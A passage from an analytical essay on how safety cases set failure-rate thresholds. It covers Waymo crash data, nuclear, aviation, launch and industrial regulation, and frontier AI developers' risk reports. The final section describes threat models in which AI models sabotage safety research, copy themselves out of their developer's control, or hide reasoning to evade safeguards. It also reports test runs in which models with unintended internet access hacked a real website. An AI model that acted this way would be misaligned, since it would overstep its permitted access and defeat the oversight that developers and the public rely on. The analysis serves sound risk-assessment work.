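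In one of the paper's examples, each test car drives 10,000 kilometres a month. The assessor is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per kilometre. Over the first 100 car-months, a rate that low adds at most one percentage point to the chance of an accident, so the assessor can treat it as zero.

| Month | Cars | Clean car-months so far | Confidence horizon in car-months |
|---|---|---|---|
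| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet stays at nine cars, the horizon of 39 car-months lasts 4.3 months. Another month without a failure would extend the horizon to 66 car-months, or 7.3 months. If the developer had gone from one car to nine after the first month, the horizon of three car-months would have lasted ten days.

Growth in production uses up the horizon in the same way. In another example, five vehicles accumulate 120 vehicle-months in a two-year pilot. Prior confidence is high enough to make k = 5, so the horizon is 600 vehicle-months. If the manufacturer then adds ten vehicles a month, the growing fleet will use up those 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year, the horizon does not fall below 15.4 months.

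Like the expected failure rate, the method gives the probability of an event averaged over the possible values of θ. Bishop and colleagues consider it needlessly pessimistic to predict mishaps from a bound on θ, because that ignores the chance that the system has no dangerous fault. However, the 90% applies again each time the developer extends the period, so the chance of a mishap over the life of the fleet can exceed 10%. If P really is the probability that the system never causes a mishap, that chance cannot exceed 20%.

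The method only works until the first mishap, after which confidence drops to zero. This is reasonable for a small test fleet but not for a large one. Cars with an acceptable mishap rate of 10⁻⁸ per kilometre have a 10% chance of a mishap in their first 10 million kilometres and a 50% chance by 70 million. Assessors can use ordinary statistics once there have been many mishaps, but it is harder to assess the cars when there have been only a few.

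### Waymo's record

For deaths and serious injuries, Waymo is still at that intermediate stage. The company compares its crashes with police records of human driving in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the places where it drives most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
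|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals use the exact Poisson method that Waymo applies to its crash rates, but treat the human rate as known. Waymo's calculations show that uncertainty about the human rate barely matters, because that rate is based on billions of miles.

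The reduction varied by type of crash. Waymo had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93. It had 88 rear-end crashes that caused injuries, only 48% fewer than human drivers would have had. The Waymo car could have done little to prevent some of these. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

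Other data also favour Waymo. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Safe Home Alabama's summary of an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study, gives a 68% reduction in crashes that people would typically report to the police. Insurance claims avoid some problems with police records. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles, and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars.

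### Serious injuries and deaths

The table below shows the results of applying a uniform prior to Waymo's record. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because its vehicles have driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks incidents, lists one fatal collision, which happened in San Francisco in January 2025. The last row of the table assumes that there were no others.

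| Crashes per million miles | Waymo's count | Human drivers | Expected rate | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death, all areas | 3 | 0.21 | 0.015 | 0.029 |
| Serious injury or death, Atlanta only | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Death, all areas | 1 | 0.011 | 0.0074 | 0.017 |

For serious injuries overall, the choice between the expected rate and the pessimistic bound makes no difference if the threshold is the human rate, because both of Waymo's figures are well below it. The choice would matter if a regulator required a tenfold improvement on the human rate. The threshold would then be 0.021, and Waymo would pass on its expected rate but fail on the bound.

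Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance, so a clean record is weak evidence on its own. An assessor who thinks the cars perform similarly in every city can also use evidence from the other four areas, but must then justify that assumption.

Waymo's expected death rate is below the human rate, but its pessimistic bound is not. An assessor can therefore say that a death is less likely on Waymo's next mile than on an average American mile, but cannot say with 95% confidence that the cars' long-run death rate is below the human one. A second death would overturn even the first conclusion by raising the expected rate to 0.0111, just above the human rate of 0.0109. Even with no deaths, Waymo would still be slightly short of RAND's 275 million miles.

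The comparison for deaths is also rough. The human figure covers all American roads, including freeways and country roads. It counts deaths per mile driven by any vehicle, whereas Waymo's figure counts every fatal crash that involved one of its cars. Since the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, this difference in counting makes Waymo look somewhat worse than it should.

A safety case also has to define which deaths count as failures. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a death in Dallas in August 2026, outside the areas and dates of Waymo's published comparison. The death would count as a fatal crash involving Waymo, but might not count as one that the self-driving system caused.

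Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports a more favourable prior than the uniform one. But reconstructions of human drivers' crashes cannot reveal mistakes that only a computer would make.

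Waymo uses a safety case, not its crash record, to judge whether its cars are "safe enough" before releasing each version. After release, it uses the crash record to check whether the process worked.

### Software updates

Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles combines many versions of its software because splitting the miles by version would leave too little data for each. But an update can make a car worse, and the combined rate would take a long time to show it.

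Zhao and colleagues calculate how much an old version's record can contribute in a case where the old version has completed the 69 million clean miles it needed and the assessor has some confidence that the new version is no worse.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

If the assessor is only 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more miles than the old one did from scratch. The old version's assessment started from a stronger assumption, 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement. Past a certain point, more failure-free miles on the old version raise the requirement further. Those miles suggest that the old version almost never fails, but they provide no favorable evidence about the new version in the 20% of cases where it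 is worse.

A recent recall shows why the assumption needs checking. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company updated its software in November 2025. A year later, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the update. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so the crash statistics above would not reveal the problem.

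Developers sometimes point instead to a fall in disengagements, when a human safety driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues warn against using this trend as evidence of safety. As the software improves, safety drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, so they may miss dangers they would once have noticed.

### Changing roads and imperfect records

The same calculation applies when a car moves to a new city, because its failure rate may change there. Waymo's main operating areas get little snow and, according to Quartz (2026), its cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. The threshold also varies by city, because the human rate of serious crashes is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

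The human figures are also incomplete, as IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo corrects the human figures for injuries but does not correct those for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its own cars look slightly worse in those categories. Companies running driverless cars had to report any physical contact until new reporting thresholds took effect in June 2025, according to IIHS. An assessor who compared all reported crashes before and after that date could mistake the rule change for an improvement in safety.

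Waymo's serious-injury count may also rise later. The company includes a crash only if a police report describes an injury as incapacitating or fatal, and marks the case as unknown if it has not obtained the report. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes a case that might still lack such a report. In June 2026, an SUV ran into a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Adding three crashes to the count would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%. The expected rate would be 0.026 per million miles and the bound 0.044, still well below the human rate.

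Missing detail about what went wrong is harder to correct for. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor that can intervene needlessly or miss a danger, and showed that an assessor who doesn't know which failure occurred can be too optimistic. Crash totals can hide a similar problem. If an update prevented ten rear-end injury crashes and caused ten more pedestrian injuries, Waymo's total would stay the same, but its pedestrian count would rise from 7 to 17. Waymo publishes its crashes by type, so outsiders can look for such changes.

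A detailed log may not be enough to determine what kind of failure occurred. If a monitor brakes and no accident follows, the braking may still have been unnecessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without it, including how other road users would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad assume in their calculations that these judgements are correct. In their example, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two missed dangers and two needless interventions. Misjudging a single decision could raise the number of missed dangers from two to three.

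### The cost of delay

A regulator who waits for better evidence may leave people exposed to the risks of human driving. RAND researchers modelled the effects of waiting before there was a driving record like Waymo's. According to Waymo's description of the study, they found that releasing cars only marginally safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But the researchers assumed the cars' crash rates, which a real regulator doesn't know. If the cars are worse than human drivers, early release leads to more deaths.

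Waymo calculated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days while driving about 4 million miles a week. At that rate, stopping the service for a year would result in about 46 more such crashes if human drivers covered the same miles.

A regulator using the expected rate would estimate that Waymo's cars result in 3.5 fewer deaths per billion miles than human drivers, while one using the 95% bound would estimate 6.6 more. These estimates differ by about two deaths a year at the current 4 million miles a week, but by about 1,000 a year if the cars drove 100 billion miles annually. The case for caution is therefore much stronger when approving a national fleet than when continuing the present service.

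A regulator could let the service continue but postpone expansion until the bound for deaths falls below the human rate. With one death so far, that requires 435 million miles in total. Waymo would have to drive another 164 million miles without a death, which would take about nine months at the present pace. If Waymo would otherwise have doubled its mileage over that period, postponing expansion would mean 164 million fewer driverless miles. Those miles would have prevented about 33 serious-injury crashes and 0.6 deaths at the expected rates, but would have caused about one extra death at the bound.

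On these figures, a doubling looks worthwhile even though Waymo fails on the bound for deaths, because the evidence on serious injuries is so strong. The figures do not include the risk that a faulty update reaches every car at once, or that a public reaction to early deaths delays safer cars. Both risks are reasons to expand in stages and install each update on a small part of the fleet first.

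## Which number regulated industries use

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants usually can't rely on counting accidents, as Waymo can with its crashes, because they have to decide before enough have happened. In each of the four fields below, the threshold applies to an average or expected number, and most of the caution comes from separate requirements.

| Field | Threshold | Number compared with it | Epistemic uncertainty | Caution added elsewhere |
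|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | 10⁻⁴ core-damage accidents per reactor-year | Mean of the distribution | Partly inside the mean, partly a matter of judgement | Several layers of defence |
| Large aircraft | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition | Average over the fleet's flights | Conservative assumptions | No single failure may be catastrophic |
| US commercial launches | 10⁻⁴ casualties among the public per launch | Expected number | Analysis covers all known sources | Limits on the harm from a failed flight |
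| Industrial safety functions (IEC 61508) | 10⁻ⁿ per demand for level n | Average probability of failure | Over 90% confidence on one route | Backup hardware and fault detection |

US regulators of toxic chemicals have often done the opposite and put the caution into the risk estimate itself.

### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses mean values when a plant's owner asks to change the terms on which it holds its licence. NRC's *RG 1.174* gives these guidelines for core damage, per year of operating one reactor:

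- If the change adds less than 10⁻⁶, the NRC will consider it without a calculation of the plant's total.
- If it adds between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the owner has to show that the total is below 10⁻⁴.
- If it adds more than 10⁻⁵, the NRC will not normally consider it.

The figures for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times lower. NRC (1997) already intended the totals to be compared with mean estimates that cover every kind of initiating event, inside and outside the plant.

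To calculate the mean, analysts give each uncertain input, such as the failure rate of a pump, a probability distribution. They draw a value for each input, calculate how often the core would be damaged, and repeat this many times. The average of the results is an expected rate that accounts for uncertainty about the inputs. Analysts can also add the mean risks from fires, floods and earthquakes to get the mean of the total.

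The NRC warns about inputs that share a parameter. Suppose cooling fails only if two identical pumps both fail, and their common failure rate has a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 1. An analyst who draws a separate rate for each pump will underestimate the mean probability of cooling failure by a factor of 2.7. With three pumps, the factor is 20.

A regulator that judges by the mean accepts a sizeable chance that the true rate is above the threshold. If a plant's core-damage frequency has the same lognormal spread and a mean of 10⁻⁴, the true frequency has a 31% chance of being above 10⁻⁴, and the 95% bound is about 3 × 10⁻⁴.

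The mean leaves out some uncertainty. Analysts can weight rival models by their plausibility, as they do for earthquakes, but more often they adopt one model and check how much the result changes under another. The NRC considers it difficult, if not impossible, to quantify risks that nobody has analysed, such as the influence of an organisation's performance on safety. It therefore treats the numerical limits as approximate and examines an application more closely as the results approach them.

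The NRC also requires defence in depth, partly because the calculation leaves out unknown failure mechanisms. The plant should resist hazards, prevent core damage if something goes wrong, contain the radioactive material if the core is damaged, and protect the public from any release. A low mean alone does not satisfy this requirement. An owner who combines several changes also should not offset a higher risk from fairly common events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with a lower risk from rare ones, such as earthquakes, even if the overall mean does not rise.

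Applicants with new designs may have more choice about which number to use. In March, NRC (2026) published a rule that created an additional framework for licensing commercial plants. Under this framework, applicants propose their own risk metrics and corresponding performance objectives, according to Mondaq's *Navigating nuclear what part 53 previews for future rulemakings*.

### Aircraft

Aircraft regulators set a probability limit for each failure condition, a dangerous state that one or more failures or errors can produce. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes an accepted way to meet the agency's rules for large aircraft. A catastrophic condition, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁵ for less severe conditions.

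The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from a rough division of an accident budget. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, to the aircraft's systems. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹ per hour. An average suits this kind of budget because the shares add up to the total.

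The FAA defines this average as the predicted number of occurrences over the life of every aircraft of the type, divided by the fleet's total flight hours. It averages over flights, but an applicant could calculate it from a single best estimate of each component's failure rate. It equals the expected failure rate only if the prediction also averages over uncertainty about those rates.

The FAA limits how far an applicant can dilute a risk by averaging. Suppose a failure can happen only during landing and has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, this is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within the limit. The FAA instead has the applicant divide the probability per flight by one hour, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. This is too high, even with the factor of three that the FAA allows in interpreting "on the order of". A developer of a learned system could dilute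 the system's failure rate in the same way by counting many easy demands.

Data on component failures are rarely precise, and the FAA asks applicants to allow for this "in a conservative way that does not compromise safety". An applicant who cannot validate a critical assumption needs to either add conservatism to the analysis or design, or show that the conclusion holds across the range of uncertainty. Two applicants could follow this advice and still report different percentiles of the same distribution.

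The strictest requirement is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is estimated to be. Engineers must assume that any one component will fail. Several failures count as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent. An applicant would have trouble showing this for two copies of one AI model, because Bhardwaj and colleagues found that both copies failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did.

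The FAA accepts that exhaustively testing complex software may be impossible and relies on development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. The process is more rigorous where a malfunction would do more harm, but it does not produce a failure rate. Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, asked how confident regulators had been in the 10⁻⁹ failure rate when they certified flight-control software, and found no answer in the software standard of the time. Development assurance also transfers poorly to learned systems, because checking a neural network's code against its requirements reveals little about what the network learned in training.

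### Rocket launches

US launch rules limit the expected number of casualties, which combines the probability of a failure with the harm it would do. Under eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, as it stood in August 2026, a launch may expose the public to no more than 10⁻⁴ expected casualties. A separate limit of 10⁻⁶ on each individual's probability of casualty prevents an operator from concentrating nearly all the risk on one household.

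The operator's analysis must account for all known sources of uncertainty. Its results must either be consistent with evidence from earlier mishaps and tests or be more conservative. Some inputs are worst cases, including the worst weather in which the operator might launch.

A further rule, for unlikely but severe harm, is based on conditional expected casualties, the average number of casualties if a particular failure happens. Suppose a rocket has a 2% chance of failing over a populated area, and such a failure would cause 0.004 casualties on average. The expected number is 0.00008, which is within the limit of 0.0001, but the conditional number of 0.004 is four times the 0.001 that the rules allow without further protection. The operator then needs either a system that can end the flight early or enough demonstrated reliability to satisfy the regulator.

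If engineers halved the probability of failure, the expected number of casualties would halve but the conditional number would stay at 0.004. This rule therefore gives some protection against an overconfident failure rate, but a 95% bound from the same flawed analysis would not. The rule still depends on an accurate estimate of the harm from a failure, and on the operator foreseeing how the rocket might fail.

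The rules also restrict the choice of prior for a new vehicle. If a rocket has flown fewer than two times, the operator must estimate its failure probability from the outcomes of all previous flights of vehicles that were developed and launched in similar circumstances. If 6 of 20 such flights failed, the operator has to start from a failure probability of around 30%, even if its engineers calculate 2%. After the second flight, the operator must use a statistically valid method to include the vehicle's own record in the estimate.

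### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the equipment that shuts down a refinery when pressure rises too high. It grades each safety function by a safety integrity level, or SIL. As Bloomfield and colleagues explain, a function at level n that acts only occasionally has an average probability of failure between 10⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ and 10⁻ⁿ per demand. The upper limit is therefore 0.01 for SIL 2 and 0.001 for SIL 3.

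Here the average is usually over time. A valve that jams unnoticed stays jammed until somebody tests it, so the chance that it fails on demand grows between tests. If jams occur at a rate of λ per hour and tests are T hours apart, the average probability of failure on demand is about λT/2.

The standard requires explicit confidence on route 2H, one of its routes to compliance, which relies on failure data from the field. According to PTQ (2024), a trade magazine for the refining industry, engineers on this route account for uncertainty in the data and improve the system until they have more than 90% confidence that it meets the target. The other route, 1H, sets requirements for backup hardware and for the share of failures that are safe or detected. A complex component with no backup can reach SIL 2 if that share is above 90%.

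The confidence requirement can change the outcome of a safety assessment. Suppose valves of one type have jammed three times in two million hours, and a plant tests its valve once a year.

| Jamming rate used | Rate per million hours | Average probability of failure | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 1.5 | 0.0066 | SIL 2 |
| Bayesian mean, uniform prior | 2.0 | 0.0088 | SIL 2 |
| Classical 90% bound | 3.3 | 0.0146 | SIL 1 |

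Testing every six months would halve the last figure to 0.0073 and bring the valve back into SIL 2. Engineers can meet the demand for confidence fairly easily here, because they have millions of hours of data and can reduce the failure probability by testing more often. Neither remedy is available for a permanent fault in software.

For software, assessors have made informal allowances. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a habit of treating a system as SIL 1 when the evidence points to SIL 2, and suspect that lowering the level by one is sometimes not enough. Two of them had worked on a study of computers in Britain's nuclear industry. The study recommended that assessors should be as confident as reasonably practicable in a claimed failure rate, but the industry had not adopted this principle by 2007.

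At Sizewell B, the informal discount on the main protection software, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, also affected the rest of the safety case. According to Littlewood, the reactor's overall protection needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, and the original plan had assigned 10⁻³ to a hardwired backup. The reactor got its licence after assessors judged the backup ten times less likely to fail than they had thought, which brought the product back to 10⁻⁷. Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the systems fail independently.

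### Toxic substances

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has traditionally used an upper-bound estimate of a chemical's potency when assessing its cancer risk. At sites in Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste, the EPA combines this estimate with the exposure of someone who has unusually high contact with the pollution. This is meant to give a lifetime cancer risk that the true risk is unlikely to exceed. The EPA generally considers action when the estimated risk is above a range of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴.

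Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser criticized this practice in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986). They argued that conservative estimates distort priorities, because the amount of conservatism varies between substances, and that regulators should use expected values. Suppose two sites each expose 100,000 people and cost the same to clean up. The first contains a well-understood chemical, with a mean cancer risk of 8 × 10⁻⁵ and an upper bound of 10⁻⁴. The second has a mean of 10⁻⁵ and an upper bound of 10⁻³. An agency that can afford only one clean-up and ranks sites by their upper bounds will choose the second, preventing one expected cancer instead of eight. Multiplying several upper bounds makes the inconsistency worse, because it makes sites with more uncertain inputs look more dangerous.

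Adam Finkel defended conservatism in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), questioning whether the estimates were as exaggerated as critics assumed. Some people are much more susceptible to a chemical than others, and an assessment may leave out some of the chemical's effects or its interactions with other chemicals. An estimate that looks like an upper bound for a typical person may be about right for a susceptible one. Underestimating a risk can also be worse than overestimating it, since people who live near a contaminated site bear the harm while others save the cost of cleaning it up.

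Nichols and Zeckhauser have the better argument about ranking sites, because an agency with a fixed budget prevents more cancers by comparing mean risks. Finkel's points are mostly reasons to doubt that the calculated mean is the true mean. An analyst can include variation in susceptibility in the mean, and a regulator can lower the threshold if one kind of error is worse than the other. With either step, others can see how much caution went into the decision.

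Regulators can seldom tell from observation how exaggerated the estimates are. If a chemical adds a lifetime cancer risk of 10⁻⁵ for each of 10,000 people, it causes 0.1 expected cases in a group where about 4,000 people will get cancer anyway. An estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction without anyone noticing. A chemical regulator may therefore never find out whether its caution was worthwhile, whereas airlines learn about their mistakes from crashes.

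### How often certified claims prove wrong

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that the calculated number may not be the weakest part of a safety case. The aircraft entered service in May 2017, and regulators grounded it in March 2019 after two crashes. There were fewer than 400 of them, so even flying continuously they could have logged at most about 6.4 million hours. The crash rate was therefore at least 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, three times the original allowance for all catastrophic system failures combined and 300 times the limit for a single failure condition.

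In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor caused software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. A 95% bound on the sensor's failure rate would have relied on the same assumption. The FAA's 2024 guidance carries out Congress's instruction, in a 2020 law, to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of how long pilots take to respond to them.

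At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled the backup power for several reactors at once, and three cores melted. By then, the world's commercial reactors had operated for roughly 14,000 reactor-years. At a rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, the expected number of damaged cores would be 1.4. The three best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, damaged five. If reactors failed independently, the chance of five or more would be only 1.4%. If Fukushima counts as one event, the total is three, and the chance of three or more is 17%. The record is weak evidence that the average accident rate was above 10⁻⁴, but strong evidence that reactors on one site can fail together. The NRC's guideline also did not apply to most of these reactors, because they operated outside the US.

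Both examples are famous for failing, so they don't show how often certified claims are wrong. The aircraft that Littlewood reviewed in 2007 had a mixed but mostly good record. The Airbus A320 had several accidents early in its service, but later had a low accident rate. Airbus attributed none of the early accidents directly to software. The Boeing 777's record was very good. Littlewood also cites an estimate of about 10⁻⁷ software failures per hour for each aircraft system. That is 100 times the limit for a catastrophic condition, although the estimate may include less serious failures.

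Even a small share of wrong claims can dominate a mean. Suppose ten aircraft types each have 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and the applicants claim 10⁻⁹ for all 1,000 of them.

| Claims that are wrong, with a true rate of 10⁻⁶ | Average rate over the 1,000 conditions | Multiple of the claimed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 11 |
| 50 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 51 |

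An assessor who cannot tell which claims are wrong should use the average as the expected rate for each condition. A reported mean of 10⁻⁹ is therefore accurate to within a factor of two only if no more than about one claim in 1,000 is wrong by this much. The two-level formula from Bishop and colleagues gives the same answer. They think safety claims are usually not very dangerously wrong, but they found hardly any technical work on including this possibility in risk estimates. They also think that regulators already act as if claims may be wrong when they monitor new systems and introduce them in small numbers, but that the official figure leaves out this doubt.

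### Systems with no failure history

The FAA has kept the Concorde-era limits because the resulting level of safety has remained acceptable in service. This is good evidence that an average can work as the official number for aircraft. It doesn't show how much using the average contributed to safety, because the same aircraft also had backup systems, controlled software development and decades of component data. Nobody has certified a comparable fleet using 95% bounds, so it is unknown whether that fleet would have been safer or how much later it would have entered service.

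Caution outside the failure-rate calculation also costs money. Littlewood describes the licensing of Sizewell B as very costly, even though the target for its software was modest. By 2007 the software had no reported failures in operation, but that record cannot show whether the extra precautions were necessary.

A new kind of learned system has no service record and no established data on its components, so a developer who uses the aviation industry's average without its other protections adopts only the less cautious half of the method. The launch rule for new rockets is a closer model, since it requires an estimate for a system with little or no history. It works because rockets fail often and visibly enough to provide a record of similar vehicles. To apply it to AI, a regulator would need to know how earlier systems had performed after release, including those whose developers would rather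 not publish their failures, and to decide which systems are similar. If 2 of 20 earlier systems had turned out to be unsafe, a developer might have to start by assuming a 10% chance that the next one is unsafe. That figure could be too low if the new system were much more capable than the other 20.

The FAA also lets applicants start with an extra-conservative analysis when a new design lacks adequate data. They can then use data from service to relax the resulting restrictions, such as short intervals between checks. A regulator of learned systems could similarly require a pessimistic bound for a small first deployment, then switch to the expected failure rate once the system had a long enough record in real use. This would fail if the first users were unrepresentative, or if the first serious failure could do irreversible harm.

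## What frontier AI developers and their reviewers report

A US launch operator must keep expected public casualties at or below 10⁻⁴ per launch. Frontier AI developers mostly describe catastrophic risk in words instead, such as "low" and "very unlikely", which could mean an expected rate, a pessimistic bound or neither. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a detailed example. It covers the company's models as of July 15, including Mythos 5 and a more capable, unreleased model called Model 2.

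### Expected harm without numbers

One of the threats in Anthropic's risk report is misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model does lasting damage on its own, for example by undermining safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that its safeguards fail to prevent. This risk is a mean, and it is narrower than a failure rate that counts every failure, because it leaves out mistakes that don't come from misalignment.

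Anthropic divides the risk by the kind of misalignment behind it, and treats each part as a product:

expected harm = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Mowshowitz accepts this as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure the terms. Anthropic states its conclusions about them in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Conclusion about the risk | Would safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
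|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to some situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Deliberately engineered by someone | Risk is low | No separate claim |

Phrases such as "very unlikely" cover wide ranges. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses that phrase for probabilities of up to 10%, whereas US intelligence analysts use it for 5 to 20%. Suppose the chance of a global AI catastrophe is 2%, and severe misalignment in most situations would raise it to 3% unless safeguards worked. This is a 50% proportional increase, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gives an increase of at least that size as an example of the harm it prioritises. If safeguards fail 40% of the time, a 10% probability of such misalignment adds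 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.0004 to the chance of catastrophe, while a 1% probability, which the climate panel would also call "very unlikely", adds 0.00004.

Anthropic bases its judgement that severe, widespread misalignment is "very unlikely" on four weaker conclusions. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on each of two sources of evidence, its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current models' behaviour. It considers it "somewhat unlikely" based on each of two others, experiments with deliberately bad training processes and a review of how it trained the current models.

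Weak arguments can combine into a strong one if they are independent. Suppose an assessor starts at a probability of 50%, and each argument alone would lower it to 20% where Anthropic uses "unlikely" and to 40% where it uses "somewhat unlikely". The four arguments then multiply the starting odds of 1 to 1 by 1/4, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/4, which gives odds of 1 to 36, or a probability of 2.7%. If all four rest on the same observations, the probability could remain as high as 20%.

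Anthropic's claims may not fail independently. Its first claim is that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning toward a hidden goal without leaving a trace. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A model that could hide its reasoning might pass the behavioural assessment and also evade the safeguards.

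The same problem affected the method Anthropic used in April, when it separately assessed whether a model would attempt sabotage and whether the attempt would succeed. If each has a 1% chance, multiplying them gives a 0.01% chance of successful sabotage. But if the models that attempt sabotage are mostly the ones that can hide it, their chance of success might be 50%, which would raise the overall chance to 0.5%.

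### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's ratings of this risk have risen gradually. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6. In April it rated the risk for Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August its rating rose to "low".

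Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In the argument Mowshowitz reproduces, the claims imply a very low risk, but Anthropic rates it "only low due to increased uncertainty". Greater uncertainty could raise either the expected failure rate or the pessimistic bound.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.00001 if Anthropic's claims are right and 0.01 if they are wrong. If the probability that they are wrong rises from 0.1% to 1%, the expected chance of a catastrophe rises from 0.00002 to 0.00011. The 95% bound stays at 0.00001, so a company that judged by this bound would have no reason to change its rating.

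With a smooth distribution, both the mean and the 95% bound would rise. For example, if the chance of a catastrophe is lognormally distributed and its log standard deviation rises from 1 to 2 while the median stays the same, the mean grows by a factor of 4.5 and the 95% bound by a factor of 5.2. So readers can't tell from the change of label which number Anthropic had in mind.

The definition supports reading "low" as a mean. "Very low" seems to describe the expected harm if the claims are right, and "low" the expected harm once doubt about the claims is included. On that reading, "low" is the better estimate of the mean rather than an extra margin of caution. But Anthropic describes the higher rating as "an abundance of caution", which suggests that the company settled on an estimate and then raised it to be safe. A numerical estimate, with a statement of which doubts it included, would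 show which reading is right.

Mowshowitz also points out that the overall rating could hardly have been lower. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the overall risk can't be smaller than one of the risks it includes.

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that a later review found three in which a model had hacked a real website. If the runs were independent, a uniform prior would give an expected break-in rate of 0.000028 per run and a 95% upper bound of 0.000055. Ten million similar runs would then produce about 280 break-ins at the expected rate, or 550 at the upper bound.

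These figures cover cybersecurity tests in which models were assigned to attack something, so they don't carry over to ordinary use. They also count break-ins, not catastrophes. To estimate the risk of catastrophe from them, an assessor would need the probability that a break-in leads to catastrophic harm, and running more tests can't provide that.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by a security specialist, notes that in the report Anthropic also retroactively worsened one of its ratings for chemical and biological weapons, after discovering an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that are supposed to block dangerous requests. If the original calculation had assumed that the classifiers were running, neither a mean nor a bound would have reflected the gap. Errors like this belong in the record of failed safety claims that Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini suggest studying.

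### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's ratings. In its October review of the misalignment rating, METR affirmed that the risk was low but questioned the methodology, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

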